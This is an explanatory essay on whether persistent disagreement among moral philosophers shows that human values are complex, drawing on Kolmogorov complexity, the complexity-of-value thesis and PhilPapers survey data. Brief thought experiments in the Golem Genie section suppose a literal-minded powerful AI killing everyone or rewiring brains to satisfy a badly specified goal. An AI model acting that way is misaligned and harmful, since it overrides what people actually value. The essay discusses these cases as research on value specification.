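# Does Lasting Disagreement in Moral Philosophy Show That Human Values Are Complex?

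## The question and the terms it uses

Moral philosophy is the study of what is right, what is good and how people ought to live. For more than two thousand years philosophers have tried to reduce these matters to a few general principles, but they have not agreed on which ones. Some of the proposed principles fit in a sentence. Act utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures (those able to feel). Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that people should act only on principles they could rationally will to be universal law. Both views still have able defenders and critics.

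Some writers infer from this record that there is probably no short rule for what matters, because clever people have failed for centuries to find one. How good that inference is depends heavily on what the rule was supposed to describe and on what else could have kept philosophers from agreeing.

Nonconvergence is the failure of inquirers to move towards agreement on a question over a long time, despite argument and shared evidence. A disagreement that lasts a generation is not enough, because it may still be resolved, as the dispute among astronomers over whether the Earth or the Sun stood at the centre of the planets' motions was. Nonconvergence is a fact about the past, so it leaves open what would happen under better conditions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to an accurate view of what makes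 the future good and care enough to act on it. It rightly treats accuracy as a separate requirement, since people can all converge on a mistake.

### What "human values" can mean

The word "value" can stand for many things in research on value alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that people's choices show), ideal preferences, interests and values proper. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that 79% of the papers in that review neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample grew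 out of four much-cited papers and favoured other much-cited ones, so these percentages describe the influential part of the field better than the whole.

For the question of complexity, four meanings matter.

"Human values" may mean whatever drives people's behaviour. In this sense they are almost certainly complex, because they include habits, lapses of attention and the cravings that lead a smoker to buy cigarettes while trying to quit. This kind of complexity is not interesting, and we don't need the history of ethics to establish it.

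The phrase may also mean people's present judgments, or what they call good or bad, fair or unfair, when asked. Philosophers usually start from these. A third meaning is values on reflection, or what a person would value after learning the relevant facts and thinking matters through. The smoker's craving might not survive that process, and perhaps many other apparent values wouldn't either. Values on reflection could therefore turn out shorter to describe than present judgments, though they could also turn out longer.

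Last, some people use "values" to refer to moral truth, meaning facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. Moral truth could be simple even if human psychology is messy, much as the laws of motion are simpler than people's intuitions about how a thrown ball will move. Moral truth also does not follow from what people do or believe, since, as Gabriel notes, they could be mistaken.

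The differences among the four matter for the inference. Philosophers who argue over utilitarianism are mostly arguing about moral truth, or about what everyone would accept on reflection, so their disagreement is rather indirect evidence about what people actually value. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contains a related observation. If everything people value is morally relevant, and what they value cannot be compressed, then the tractable overarching principles that some philosophers look for do not exist. But it is coherent to hold that only some values are morally relevant and that those form a tractable subset, so someone could accept that people want many unrelated things and still expect a short theory of ethics.

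### How long is a description?

"Complex" also needs a definition, and the writers who use the word in this debate take theirs from computer science. Suppose one string of 64 binary digits repeats 01 to the end, and another records 64 coin flips. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes the first as "32 repetitions of '01'". The second presumably has no description simpler than the string itself. If both strings were a thousand times longer, the first description would gain a few digits, while the second would become a thousand times longer.

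The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, U is the computer or programming language that runs it, and x is the output. The definition extends from strings to numbers and functions. A person's values can count as a function that takes in possible outcomes and returns a ranking of them. The complexity of those values is then the length of the shortest program that computes the ranking.

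An object can look patternless and still have a short description. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the digits of π look random, yet a short program can generate them indefinitely. They also explain that no program can compute the complexity of every string. Each description a searcher finds sets an upper bound on K, but in general the searcher cannot tell whether a shorter one exists. A philosopher who has tried ten principles and rejected them all is in a similar position. The failures may be good evidence that no short principle exists, but they cannot prove it.

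An object's complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the shortest Java program for some object is 5,000 bits long. A programmer can write a translator in LISP that runs Java programs, then feed it those 5,000 bits. The object's complexity in LISP is therefore at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant. Computer scientists call this the invariance theorem.

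Andrey Kolmogorov thought that the constant would be hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) gives a larger estimate. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

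Changing the description language matters little to the measured length of a long novel, but it can swamp that of a moral principle. "Maximise happiness" has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits each, and comparing it with a rival principle of 300 bits means nothing if a change of language can move either figure by several hundred bits. The phrase is also short only because English speakers already know what happiness is. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe how a language can hide length in this way. If a new language stores a long string under the name j, "print j" becomes a complete description of that string, but the hidden length reappears when someone translates the program into the machine's own code. The word "happiness" hides length in the same way unless a short program can pick out happy creatures from everything else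 in the universe. Rathmanner and Hutter want to rule out rigged languages by requiring a "natural" one, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

### From lengths to probabilities

Many people think that simpler explanations deserve more initial trust, a principle known as Occam's razor. A simplicity prior quantifies this by giving each hypothesis, before any evidence comes in, a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its description length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and one a hundred bits longer starts with less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. The language constant matters a great deal here because it affects the exponent. Leonid Levin, another founder of the theory, remarked that when complexity is in an exponent, a constant is acceptable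 in practice only if it amounts to tens of bits.

A simplicity prior penalizes each long hypothesis separately. "Human values are complex" is what Rathmanner and Hutter call a partial hypothesis, meaning that it covers an enormous family of complete hypotheses, each of which specifies a particular complicated set of values. There can be something like 2^K hypotheses of length K, so the family as a whole may have appreciable weight even though each member has almost none. A person can therefore adopt a simplicity prior and still think it quite likely that values are complex, though the prior discourages confidence in any one complicated account of them.

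Evidence then shifts the weights through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. With invented numbers, if lasting disagreement has a probability of 0.9 when values are complex and 0.6 when they are simple, then:

prior odds 1 : 1 × likelihood ratio (0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5) = posterior odds 3 : 2

The probability that values are complex has risen from 50% to 60%. If disagreement had been equally probable whether or not values are complex, the ratio would have been 1 and centuries of dispute would not have been evidence about complexity. The result therefore depends heavily on the second number, 0.6, which is the probability of lasting disagreement if values are not complex. To defend any figure for it, one has to say how philosophers would have behaved if there had been a short rule to find.

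### The complexity-of-value thesis

The LessWrong wiki defines complexity of value as the thesis that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity", meaning that what people care about cannot be summarized in a few simple rules. The standard illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list, which ends in "etc.", includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

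A long list of values may still have a short description, because one simple rule might generate every item. For example, people might want freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky argues against this kind of reduction in *Complexity of value*, an entry for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A happiness maximiser with little power might well give people more freedom, since that would make them a bit happier. One with great power would find something far more efficient, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer have a reason to provide freedom. Anyone who recoils from that outcome values freedom as more than a means to happiness. A committed hedonist need not recoil, so the example is better evidence that most people are not hedonists than that the few hedonists are wrong.

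Yudkowsky divides the thesis into parts. The first is that values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. For example, someone might try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply. The second part is that clever attempts to reduce values to something simple, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce them all to pleasure, will fail. The third is that value is fragile. If a small piece of the description is missing, most of the value may be lost, as when someone dials only nine digits of a ten-digit phone number. Fragility is a separate claim because a description could be long and still tolerate errors.

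Yudkowsky supports the second part with a counting argument. He notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, below one in 10^23, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But the count applies to strings picked at random. Records of planetary positions are also long, yet they compress very well because a few laws determine the positions. Counting strings cannot settle whether human values are more like random strings or like these records, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky also argues that natural selection had no need to build human motives around one principle.

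The two statements of the thesis differ slightly. LessWrong's version is about the length of a description of what humans value. Under Yudkowsky's official truth condition, which concerns AI developers, the thesis holds if there is no "reliably knowable" way to give an AI a short specification of its goal that would achieve enough of the possible value by acceptable means. A short specification that nobody could ever recognise would make the first version false but not the second. Centuries of failed theories look like better evidence for the second, since they bear directly on what people can find and recognise. Both versions deny that a few simple rules would adequately describe what matters to people.

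### What hangs on it

If values are simple, people can give them to a machine by finding the rule and writing it down. Anyone who expects this to work has good reason to spend the next decades on ethics, narrowing down the exact rule. If values are complex, nobody will manage to write them out by hand. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" instead. The learning part is usually called value learning, which means inferring what people value from their behaviour, judgments or statements, usually so that a machine can act on it. A related idea is to point at values without spelling them out, with an instruction such as "find out what people would want on reflection, and do that". Such an instruction can be short even if the values it refers to are complex, just as the words "the text of *War and Peace*"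 refer to a very long book.

People's wants are hard to infer from their behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how well they pursue those wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about the person's competence. For example, someone who skilfully pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the actions that serve it least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because explaining the behaviour as complete incompetence is about as simple as explaining it as skill.

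The thesis may also matter less than its defenders suppose. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one reader argues that the practical question is whether people are confident enough in some exact specification to commit to it irrevocably. They obviously are not, and they would not be even if everyone were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, because someone would still have to specify diamond correctly. The reply there is that complexity also matters for modest tasks, such as getting a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the thesis matters most to people who are tempted to write such a specification soon.

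How much the record of moral philosophy should discourage such people depends on what caused the disagreement. Philosophers may have engaged in motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion they want instead of the one the evidence supports. They may share basic values but disagree because they live in different circumstances and hold different factual beliefs. Or they may face underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. To the extent that any of these would have kept philosophers disagreeing even if values were simple, it moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

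## The argument from failed moral theories to complex values

In numbered form, the argument from the history of ethics to complex values is short:

1. Many able people have looked for a simple theory of what is right or good, over a very long time.
2. Every theory they have proposed gives verdicts that many people find unacceptable, and none has won general agreement.
3. If a simple theory had fitted what people value, someone would probably have found it and most others would have accepted it.
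4. So what people value is probably not simple.

Few would dispute the first premise. The second mentions both disagreement and counterexamples, which are cases, usually imaginary, where a theory gives an answer that seems plainly wrong. One can occur without the other, since a philosopher may know every counterexample to a theory and still believe it. The third premise needs the most support because it compares the actual history with one that nobody has observed. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. Someone with strong independent reasons to think that values are simple could conclude that philosophers were unlucky in their search.

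### The merry-go-round and the genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) introduces the argument with another failed search, the one for a definition of knowledge. Since Plato, many philosophers have thought that knowledge is justified true belief, so that a person knows something if they believe it, have good reason to, and are right. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that seem to meet all three conditions without being knowledge. In a similar later case, someone looks into a field, sees a dog that looks just like a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of sight behind a hill. The belief is reasonable and true, yet most philosophers would say that the person got lucky and didn't know. Philosophers have since proposed many repaired definitions, and others have found counterexamples to the repairs, a process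 the philosopher Brian Weatherson called a merry-go-round.

Muehlhauser and Helm think that moral philosophers, too, keep proposing theories and then finding counterexamples to them. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure, implies that people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A theory based on strict duties might imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought not to stop and save the victim of a car crash. More sophisticated theories have also met counterexamples.

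To show why this might matter, they imagine a Golem Genie, named after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its owner orders, often with bad results. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles covering every possible situation, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. The genie is powerful enough to achieve its goals by methods that nobody expects. It is also completely literal and has no common sense to fill in what the principles leave out.

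Most familiar theories do badly when such a genie applies them. A genie told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, which would be easier than satisfying billions of conflicting desires. A rule against harming humans gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Philosophers haven't found a fully satisfying theory in several thousand years, so they seem unlikely to find one in the next fifty.

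The thought experiment most directly supports the claim that nobody has yet found a theory that people would want a powerful machine to enforce everywhere. This is weaker than the claim that values are complex. A theory could fail the genie's test because one of its words is vague, or because it leaves out one important thing that a future philosopher could add in a sentence.

Muehlhauser and Helm call these examples "intuition pumps", thought experiments that push a reader towards a conclusion without proving it. They concede that they cannot show that every existing theory would turn out badly, and they name thirteen types they have no space to examine, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and Kantian ethics. They expect cognitive science to provide stronger evidence. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked men which of two photographed women was more attractive, then sometimes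 secretly swapped the photographs. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. So people can be badly wrong about their own reasons, which makes their values hard to report. This doesn't show that those values are complex, because the men could have been following a very simple preference they couldn't describe.

John Danaher criticises the argument in a two-part commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He doubts that the psychological results strengthen it, and he finds the phrase "our values" hopelessly ambiguous. Many people have violent or self-destructive goals, so a machine that shared everyone's values would not obviously be safe. He therefore rewrites the argument to be about the best available moral theories. This change makes the argument clearer but also shifts its topic from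 what people value to what is moral.

In the second part of the IEET commentary, Danaher says that it is nearly impossible to prove that every moral theory, including those nobody has proposed yet, has disastrous implications. The most anyone can do is examine a representative sample, which may be enough to make confidence in the existing theories look naive. He also questions philosophers' tendency to regard a theory as a failure unless it gives acceptable results in every possible situation, however far-fetched. A very powerful machine might be able to bring the far-fetched situations about, which Danaher sees as one reason to be this strict about it.

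That reason applies to deciding what to put into such a machine, not to whether values have a short description. Suppose a short rule matches people's judgments in all but ten kinds of case. The rule plus a list of the ten exceptions is then a complete and fairly short description, even though giving the genie the rule alone would be dangerous. Counterexamples suggest a long description only if they keep coming and follow no pattern. The merry-go-round is some evidence that they keep coming, because philosophers have found new counterexamples to the repaired theories.

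Some defenders of complexity argue mainly from evolution and treat the failed searches as additional support. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that parents' love for their children and children's love for their parents are separate products of evolution. People have not derived either from the other or from a more basic value, and a mother does not need moral philosophy to love her daughter. If human motives came about through millions of years of accidents, it would be surprising for one short rule to cover them all, and more surprising still for so many clever people to have missed it.

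Yudkowsky also suggests a way to test people who say they have found the one great principle. Suppose someone proposes that a machine should maximise complexity. Asked about maternal love, they answer that relationships between parents and children are complex, so the machine would encourage mothers to love their children. This answer defends complexity by appealing to love, which suggests that the speaker really values love. A true believer would have to argue the reverse, that a mother's love matters only because it makes the world more complex, and very few people would say this.

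The evolutionary evidence does not come from the behaviour of philosophers, so whatever has kept them from agreeing cannot have distorted it. Its weakness is that it concerns the motives people have now, some of which might not survive reflection.

### When a counterexample should count

The second premise treats unacceptable verdicts as evidence against a theory. But when a theory and an intuition conflict, the intuition might be wrong. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that this happens more often than philosophers imagine. He thinks even the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might survive Gettier's cases, though perhaps this is not likely.

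His main reason is that intuitions have often been wrong. In experiments, people have judged two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. For thousands of years, slavery seemed acceptable to many people. People also thought that whales were fish, and they gave up that idea because living in water turned out not to be the most important thing that fish have in common. The theory that whales are not fish was right even though it conflicted with how people used the word "fish".

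Weatherson proposes that philosophers judge a theory by four tests:

- It should conflict with few intuitions, and preferably weak ones.
- It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences, such as making the best decision depend on how someone describes the options.
- It should pick out something important, in terms that are important themselves.
- It should be simple.

The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first test, but it may do well enough on the other three to beat its rivals. By the same reasoning, a simple moral theory could be right despite its counterexamples. Weatherson remarks that it would be good news for utilitarianism if no plausible rival were reasonably systematic.

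The fourth test is a problem here, though. If philosophers give theories credit for simplicity and overrule the intuitions that get in the way, they will tend to end up with simple theories whether or not values are simple. Favoring simplicity may be reasonable in a theory of moral truth, as it is in physics. It is much less reasonable in a theory of what people actually value, because their judgments are what the theory is supposed to describe. Someone who refuses to enter the pleasure machine isn't mistaken about their own present values, even if they are mistaken about ethics.

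Values on reflection fall somewhere in between, since people sometimes withdraw a judgment when they learn where it came from. In an example Weatherson takes from the philosopher Peter Unger, many people feel a stronger duty to relieve conspicuous suffering than suffering that is out of sight. Most of them would agree that conspicuousness makes no moral difference, so they have a reason to distrust the feeling. Counterexamples that depend on such feelings should count for little. It is harder to think of a similar discovery that would lead most people to accept the pleasure machine.

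The parallel with knowledge is also imperfect because moral philosophers tolerate counterexamples more than epistemologists do. Epistemologists usually think a convincing counterexample refutes a theory. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, says that the need to accommodate counterexamples to justified true belief is nearly universal in the field, and he recalls that the philosopher David Lewis named only two possible cases of conclusive refutation in philosophy, Gettier's and Kurt Gödel's. Moral philosophers, as Weatherson points out, rarely think that an unwelcome verdict immediately refutes utilitarianism. Utilitarians usually admit that punishing an innocent person seems wrong, but say that in certain rare cases it isn't. Several simple moral theories therefore still have defenders who know the objections well, and philosophers disagree about how much those objections matter.

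The type of counterexample may be more informative than the number. Weatherson borrows a point from the philosopher William Ramsey about words such as "game", which seem to stand for a loose cluster of features with no common core. If a word works like this, it should be easy to find things that fall under it but lack some feature in the proposed definition, and the known counterexamples to definitions of "game" are of this type. Counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are almost always the opposite type, cases that fit the definition but aren't knowledge. Ethics has plenty of both. The pleasure machine provides pleasure without seeming good, while many people would want to know that a spouse had deceived them even if knowing only made them miserable. The spouse case is the type to expect if people value many separate things, so ethics looks more like a loose cluster than knowledge does.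 This is modest evidence for complexity, since it still relies on intuitions being roughly right.

Weatherson thinks definitions of knowledge keep failing because no reasonably natural property, meaning one that marks a real and important division in the world, lies close to the way people use the word "knows". He concludes that the word may refer to the nearest natural property, even if that is some distance from usage, rather than that knowledge is complex. People would then be wrong about many cases. Similarly, someone can accept that ordinary moral judgments have no short description and still think that the correct moral theory is short.

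At the end of his paper, Weatherson reports a reply from the philosopher Peter Klein, who suggests that Gettier's cases may show that justified true belief was never a simple property, because it groups beliefs whose justification is connected to their truth with beliefs that are justified and true by coincidence. Weatherson finds the reply compelling at first sight, though he notes that few of the later counterexamples could be used to show this. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* assesses Weatherson's defence, adds a new one, and still concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

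Klein's reply also applies fairly well to ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two ways to define pleasure for a machine. It could be a "gloss" that particular regions of the human brain add to sensations, or it could be anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer. Under the first definition, a powerful machine might apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel. Under the second, it might build trillions of the tiny high-reward programs in Yudkowsky's example. A counterexample that separates two such meanings shows that "pleasure" needs a longer definition than the single word suggests, and we can see this without trusting a moral intuition.

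### How thorough the search has been

The third premise assumes that philosophers would have found a simple theory by now if one existed. Sceptics of the complexity thesis reply that philosophers have examined very few of the enormous number of simple theories. There are more than 10^30 different 100-bit strings, though each is only about as long as 12 typed characters. Even if philosophers had tested a million theories, they would have covered almost none of the possibilities.

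This reply proves less than it seems to, because most short strings are meaningless as moral theories and researchers do not search at random. Physicists found short laws without checking every possible one. But they could use precise measurements to tell when they were getting closer, and it is not obvious that moral philosophers can tell when they are.

The sceptics add that few people have tried to write precise theories. Until recently, the many utilitarians of the past sixty years had little reason to state their view exactly enough for a machine to follow. Some of the hardest problems were discovered only recently, and others, such as how to recognise pain in a brain, depend on unfinished science. The utilitarians' slow progress may therefore be a poor guide to what a serious effort could achieve in the next few decades.

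Defenders of complexity have a good answer, which is that persistent disagreement isn't the main thing that is wrong. There is no theory complete enough to disagree about. Before anyone could apply utilitarianism to every situation, they would have to settle at least the following:

- which physical processes count as pleasure, pain or preference
- whether a program has a better life if it stores a larger number as its reward
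- whether running the same mind twice counts double
- whether to maximise total happiness or average happiness
- how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people.

The last of these problems is more serious than it looks. Bostrom (2011) notes in *Infinite Ethics* that, according to modern cosmology, the universe may well contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones. If so, the totals of good and bad are both infinite, and no finite act of kindness or cruelty changes either. Theories that add up value then seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does. Philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this result, but in practice utilitarians fill such gaps by consulting their intuitions about particular cases, and a complete theory would have to describe those intuitions too.

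The incompleteness of moral theories is separate from the disagreement between them. If everyone became a utilitarian tomorrow, the disagreement would end, but utilitarianism would still have gaps. Rivalry between schools of philosophy cannot explain gaps within a single school, so these gaps are good evidence that nobody is close to writing down a usable theory.

They are weaker evidence about human values in particular. If even "maximise pleasure" needs a long specification, perhaps every set of values does, and human values might be no more complex than those of a machine that cares only about pleasure. Human values would still be hard to write down, but that would not show that people value many independent things.

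Someone might also say that having no view on a question suggests indifference to the answer. This seems plausible for some strange cases, such as whether a copied mind counts double, but not for the question of what counts as pleasure. A person who had never considered that question could still be horrified by a universe full of reward counters.

### What the failures are worth in numbers

The earlier likelihood-ratio example assumed that lasting disagreement had a probability of 0.6 if values were simple. A slightly more detailed model shows where such a number might come from. Its figures are also invented, and only their pattern matters.

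Suppose someone starts with even odds that values are complex. If they are complex, nonconvergence is 98% likely. If they are simple, there is some probability q that something else, such as motivated reasoning, prevents agreement anyway. If nothing else prevents it, philosophers still fail to agree 10% of the time, because the simple theory is hard to find. Then:

P(nonconvergence if values are simple) = q + 0.10 × (1 − q)

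| q | Nonconvergence if values are simple | Likelihood ratio | Probability that values are complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.8 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.2 | 54% |

The history of ethics is powerful evidence that values are complex when q is zero, but almost no evidence when q is 0.8. The probability that values are complex reaches 75% only if q is below about 0.25, so anyone who relies on the argument has to believe that philosophers would probably have agreed if there had been something simple to agree on. Whatever raises q would also make disagreement more likely if values are complex, but that probability is already 98%, so correcting for this changes the results in the table by less than one percentage point.

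The 10% figure depends on how thoroughly philosophers have searched. Anyone who thinks they have barely begun should use a higher one. At 50%, the probability that values are complex falls to 66% even if q is zero.

If the only obstacle is that the theory is hard to find, each further century of failure makes it less likely that it exists, and the 10% shrinks towards zero. But q does not shrink if its causes are permanent features of human psychology or of the available evidence. With q at 0.5, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, so even another ten thousand years of failure would leave the probability at about 66%. The long record of failure, which gives the argument much of its appeal, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems unless q is small.

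The result also depends on the starting odds. If q is 0.5, a person whom the evolutionary argument has already made 90% confident in complexity would move to about 94%, and someone who started at 10% would move to about 17%. The history of philosophy gives neither of them much reason to change their mind, and most of their disagreement comes from what they believed before they looked at it.

The model also treats agreement as all or nothing, but philosophers who defend opposing principles may still agree about most of the cases those principles are supposed to explain.

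## What philosophers disagree about and how much

The most detailed figures on what philosophers believe come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*) invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer at least 50 questions each, and 1,785 (23%) did. Respondents could accept a view or only lean towards it, and they could choose more than one.

When asked for the best general theory of ethics, 37.0% of respondents chose virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. Virtue ethicists start from the character traits of a good person, such as honesty and courage. Deontologists hold that people have duties, such as keeping promises, and that better results do not automatically override these duties. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and utilitarians are the best-known kind. Some respondents chose more than one theory, while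 25.0% chose only virtue ethics, 19.7% only deontology and 21.4% only consequentialism.

This is theory-level disagreement, or disagreement about general moral principles. Philosophers disagree rather less at the case level, about what to do or what is better in a particular case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Here 63.4% would switch it and 13.3% would not. In the footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, 22.0% would push him and 56.0% would not. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is like the pleasure machine, except that it provides whatever experiences people like; 76.9% would refuse to enter it and 13.3% would accept.

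Percentages are awkward to compare when one question has two possible answers and another has three. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance. A simplified version for single questions considers only respondents who gave one of the listed answers. It compares how often two of them, picked at random, would disagree with how often they would if everyone had chosen an answer at random. Among philosophers who chose a single ethical theory, two picked at random would disagree 66.3% of the time. Random choices among three theories would give 66.7%, so the score is about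 0.01.

| Question | Answers | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Best ethical theory (single choices) | virtue ethics 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4%, deontology 19.7% | 0.01 |
| Trolley | switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% | 0.43 |
| Footbridge | don't push 56.0%, push 22.0% | 0.19 |
| Experience machine | refuse 76.9%, enter 13.3% | 0.50 |
| Abortion in the first trimester | permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% | 0.52 |
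| Capital punishment | impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% | 0.38 |
| Eating animals | meat is fine 48.0%, vegetarianism 26.5%, veganism 18.4% | 0.08 |
| Would you choose immortality? | yes 44.9%, no 41.3% | 0.00 |

Philosophers agree about ethical theory barely more than they would by chance. They agree much more about most of the specific cases, including abortion and capital punishment, which have a reputation for being intractable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* lists both, along with euthanasia and meat-eating, as the usual examples of moral disagreement, but large majorities of philosophers are on the same side of each of these two questions.

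In the trolley and footbridge questions, someone whose only rule was to save as many lives as possible would switch the trolley and push the man. Someone whose only rule was never to kill an innocent person would do neither. But among respondents who gave definite answers to both questions, 67% to 84% of those who would not push would still switch, depending on which question they saw first. Roughly half of all respondents with two definite answers, or somewhat more, gave a pair that neither of these short rules produces.

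A slightly longer rule does produce it: using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Judith Jarvis Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. His death is now a means of saving them, but many people still think it is all right to divert the trolley. Either these people are wrong about this case or the rule needs another clause.

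We can't infer a philosopher's judgments about cases from their theory either. The correlation between favouring consequentialism and being willing to push is 0.42, so views on consequentialism account for only about 18% of the variation in answers about pushing.

About 80% of the survey's respondents place themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking countries, and no questions came from non-Western traditions, so the survey is weak evidence about differences between cultures. Specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge were more likely to respond than ethicists, and men more likely than women. When Bourget and Chalmers correct for both, support for switching the trolley falls by three percentage points and support for virtue ethics rises by two. These biases are too small to matter here, though people who ignored the invitation may differ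 in ways that nobody has measured. The answers on immortality are less reliable, because many respondents volunteered for that question. Among those who had to answer it, a plurality would refuse immortality. Smaller surveys of ethicists since 2020 have also found an even split on theory and large majorities on most practical questions.

### Whether philosophers are converging

A single survey cannot establish nonconvergence, which is about change over time. Bourget and Chalmers also ran a survey in 2009, and compare the two using similar departments and counting only single choices. Deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. The share giving some other answer rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. None of the three theories became more popular, although eleven years is a short time in philosophy.

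Chalmers proposes a way to measure how agreement changes over longer periods. His method is to take the questions that the members of a field considered its biggest at some past date, find the most popular answer to each today, and work out how much agreement on that answer has grown since then. He calls this growth collective convergence. The list needs to be the old one, since a question often counts as big today partly because people still disagree about it. He counts convergence as large if it matches that of mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period, and his thesis is that philosophers have not had large convergence to the truth on their big questions.

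Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers relies on a rougher comparison. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

The mathematicians have moved further ahead since then. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the best-known part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, independent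 mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

The comparison is a little unfair to philosophers. Hilbert picked problems that he expected mathematicians to solve, whereas many of Russell's had already gone unsolved for centuries. We also can't learn much about ethics from it, because Russell's book is mostly about knowledge and reality.

Chalmers's first explanation for the difference is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A computer could check that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but this would not persuade someone who rejects one of them. Arguments therefore tend to lead to more sophisticated disagreement. When Chalmers informally asked philosophers which arguments almost everyone accepts, one suggestion was the objection that simple versions of utilitarianism would allow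 doctors to take a person's organs by force to save several others. Utilitarians responded by refining their theory. Two-level utilitarians, for example, think that people should normally follow ordinary moral rules because doing so has better results than calculating the consequences each time. This refinement makes the theory's practical advice longer without lengthening its ultimate moral standard.

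He then considers seven deeper explanations:

- When philosophers find a reliable way to answer a question, it becomes part of a new science, and only the unanswered questions still count as philosophy.
- Some questions have no objectively true answer for people to converge on.
- Philosophers talk past each other because they use the same words differently.
- Philosophical claims are a long way from any clear data.
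- Careers, training and influential teachers keep people attached to their views.
- Something about human minds gets in the way.
- Humans did not evolve to be good at philosophy.

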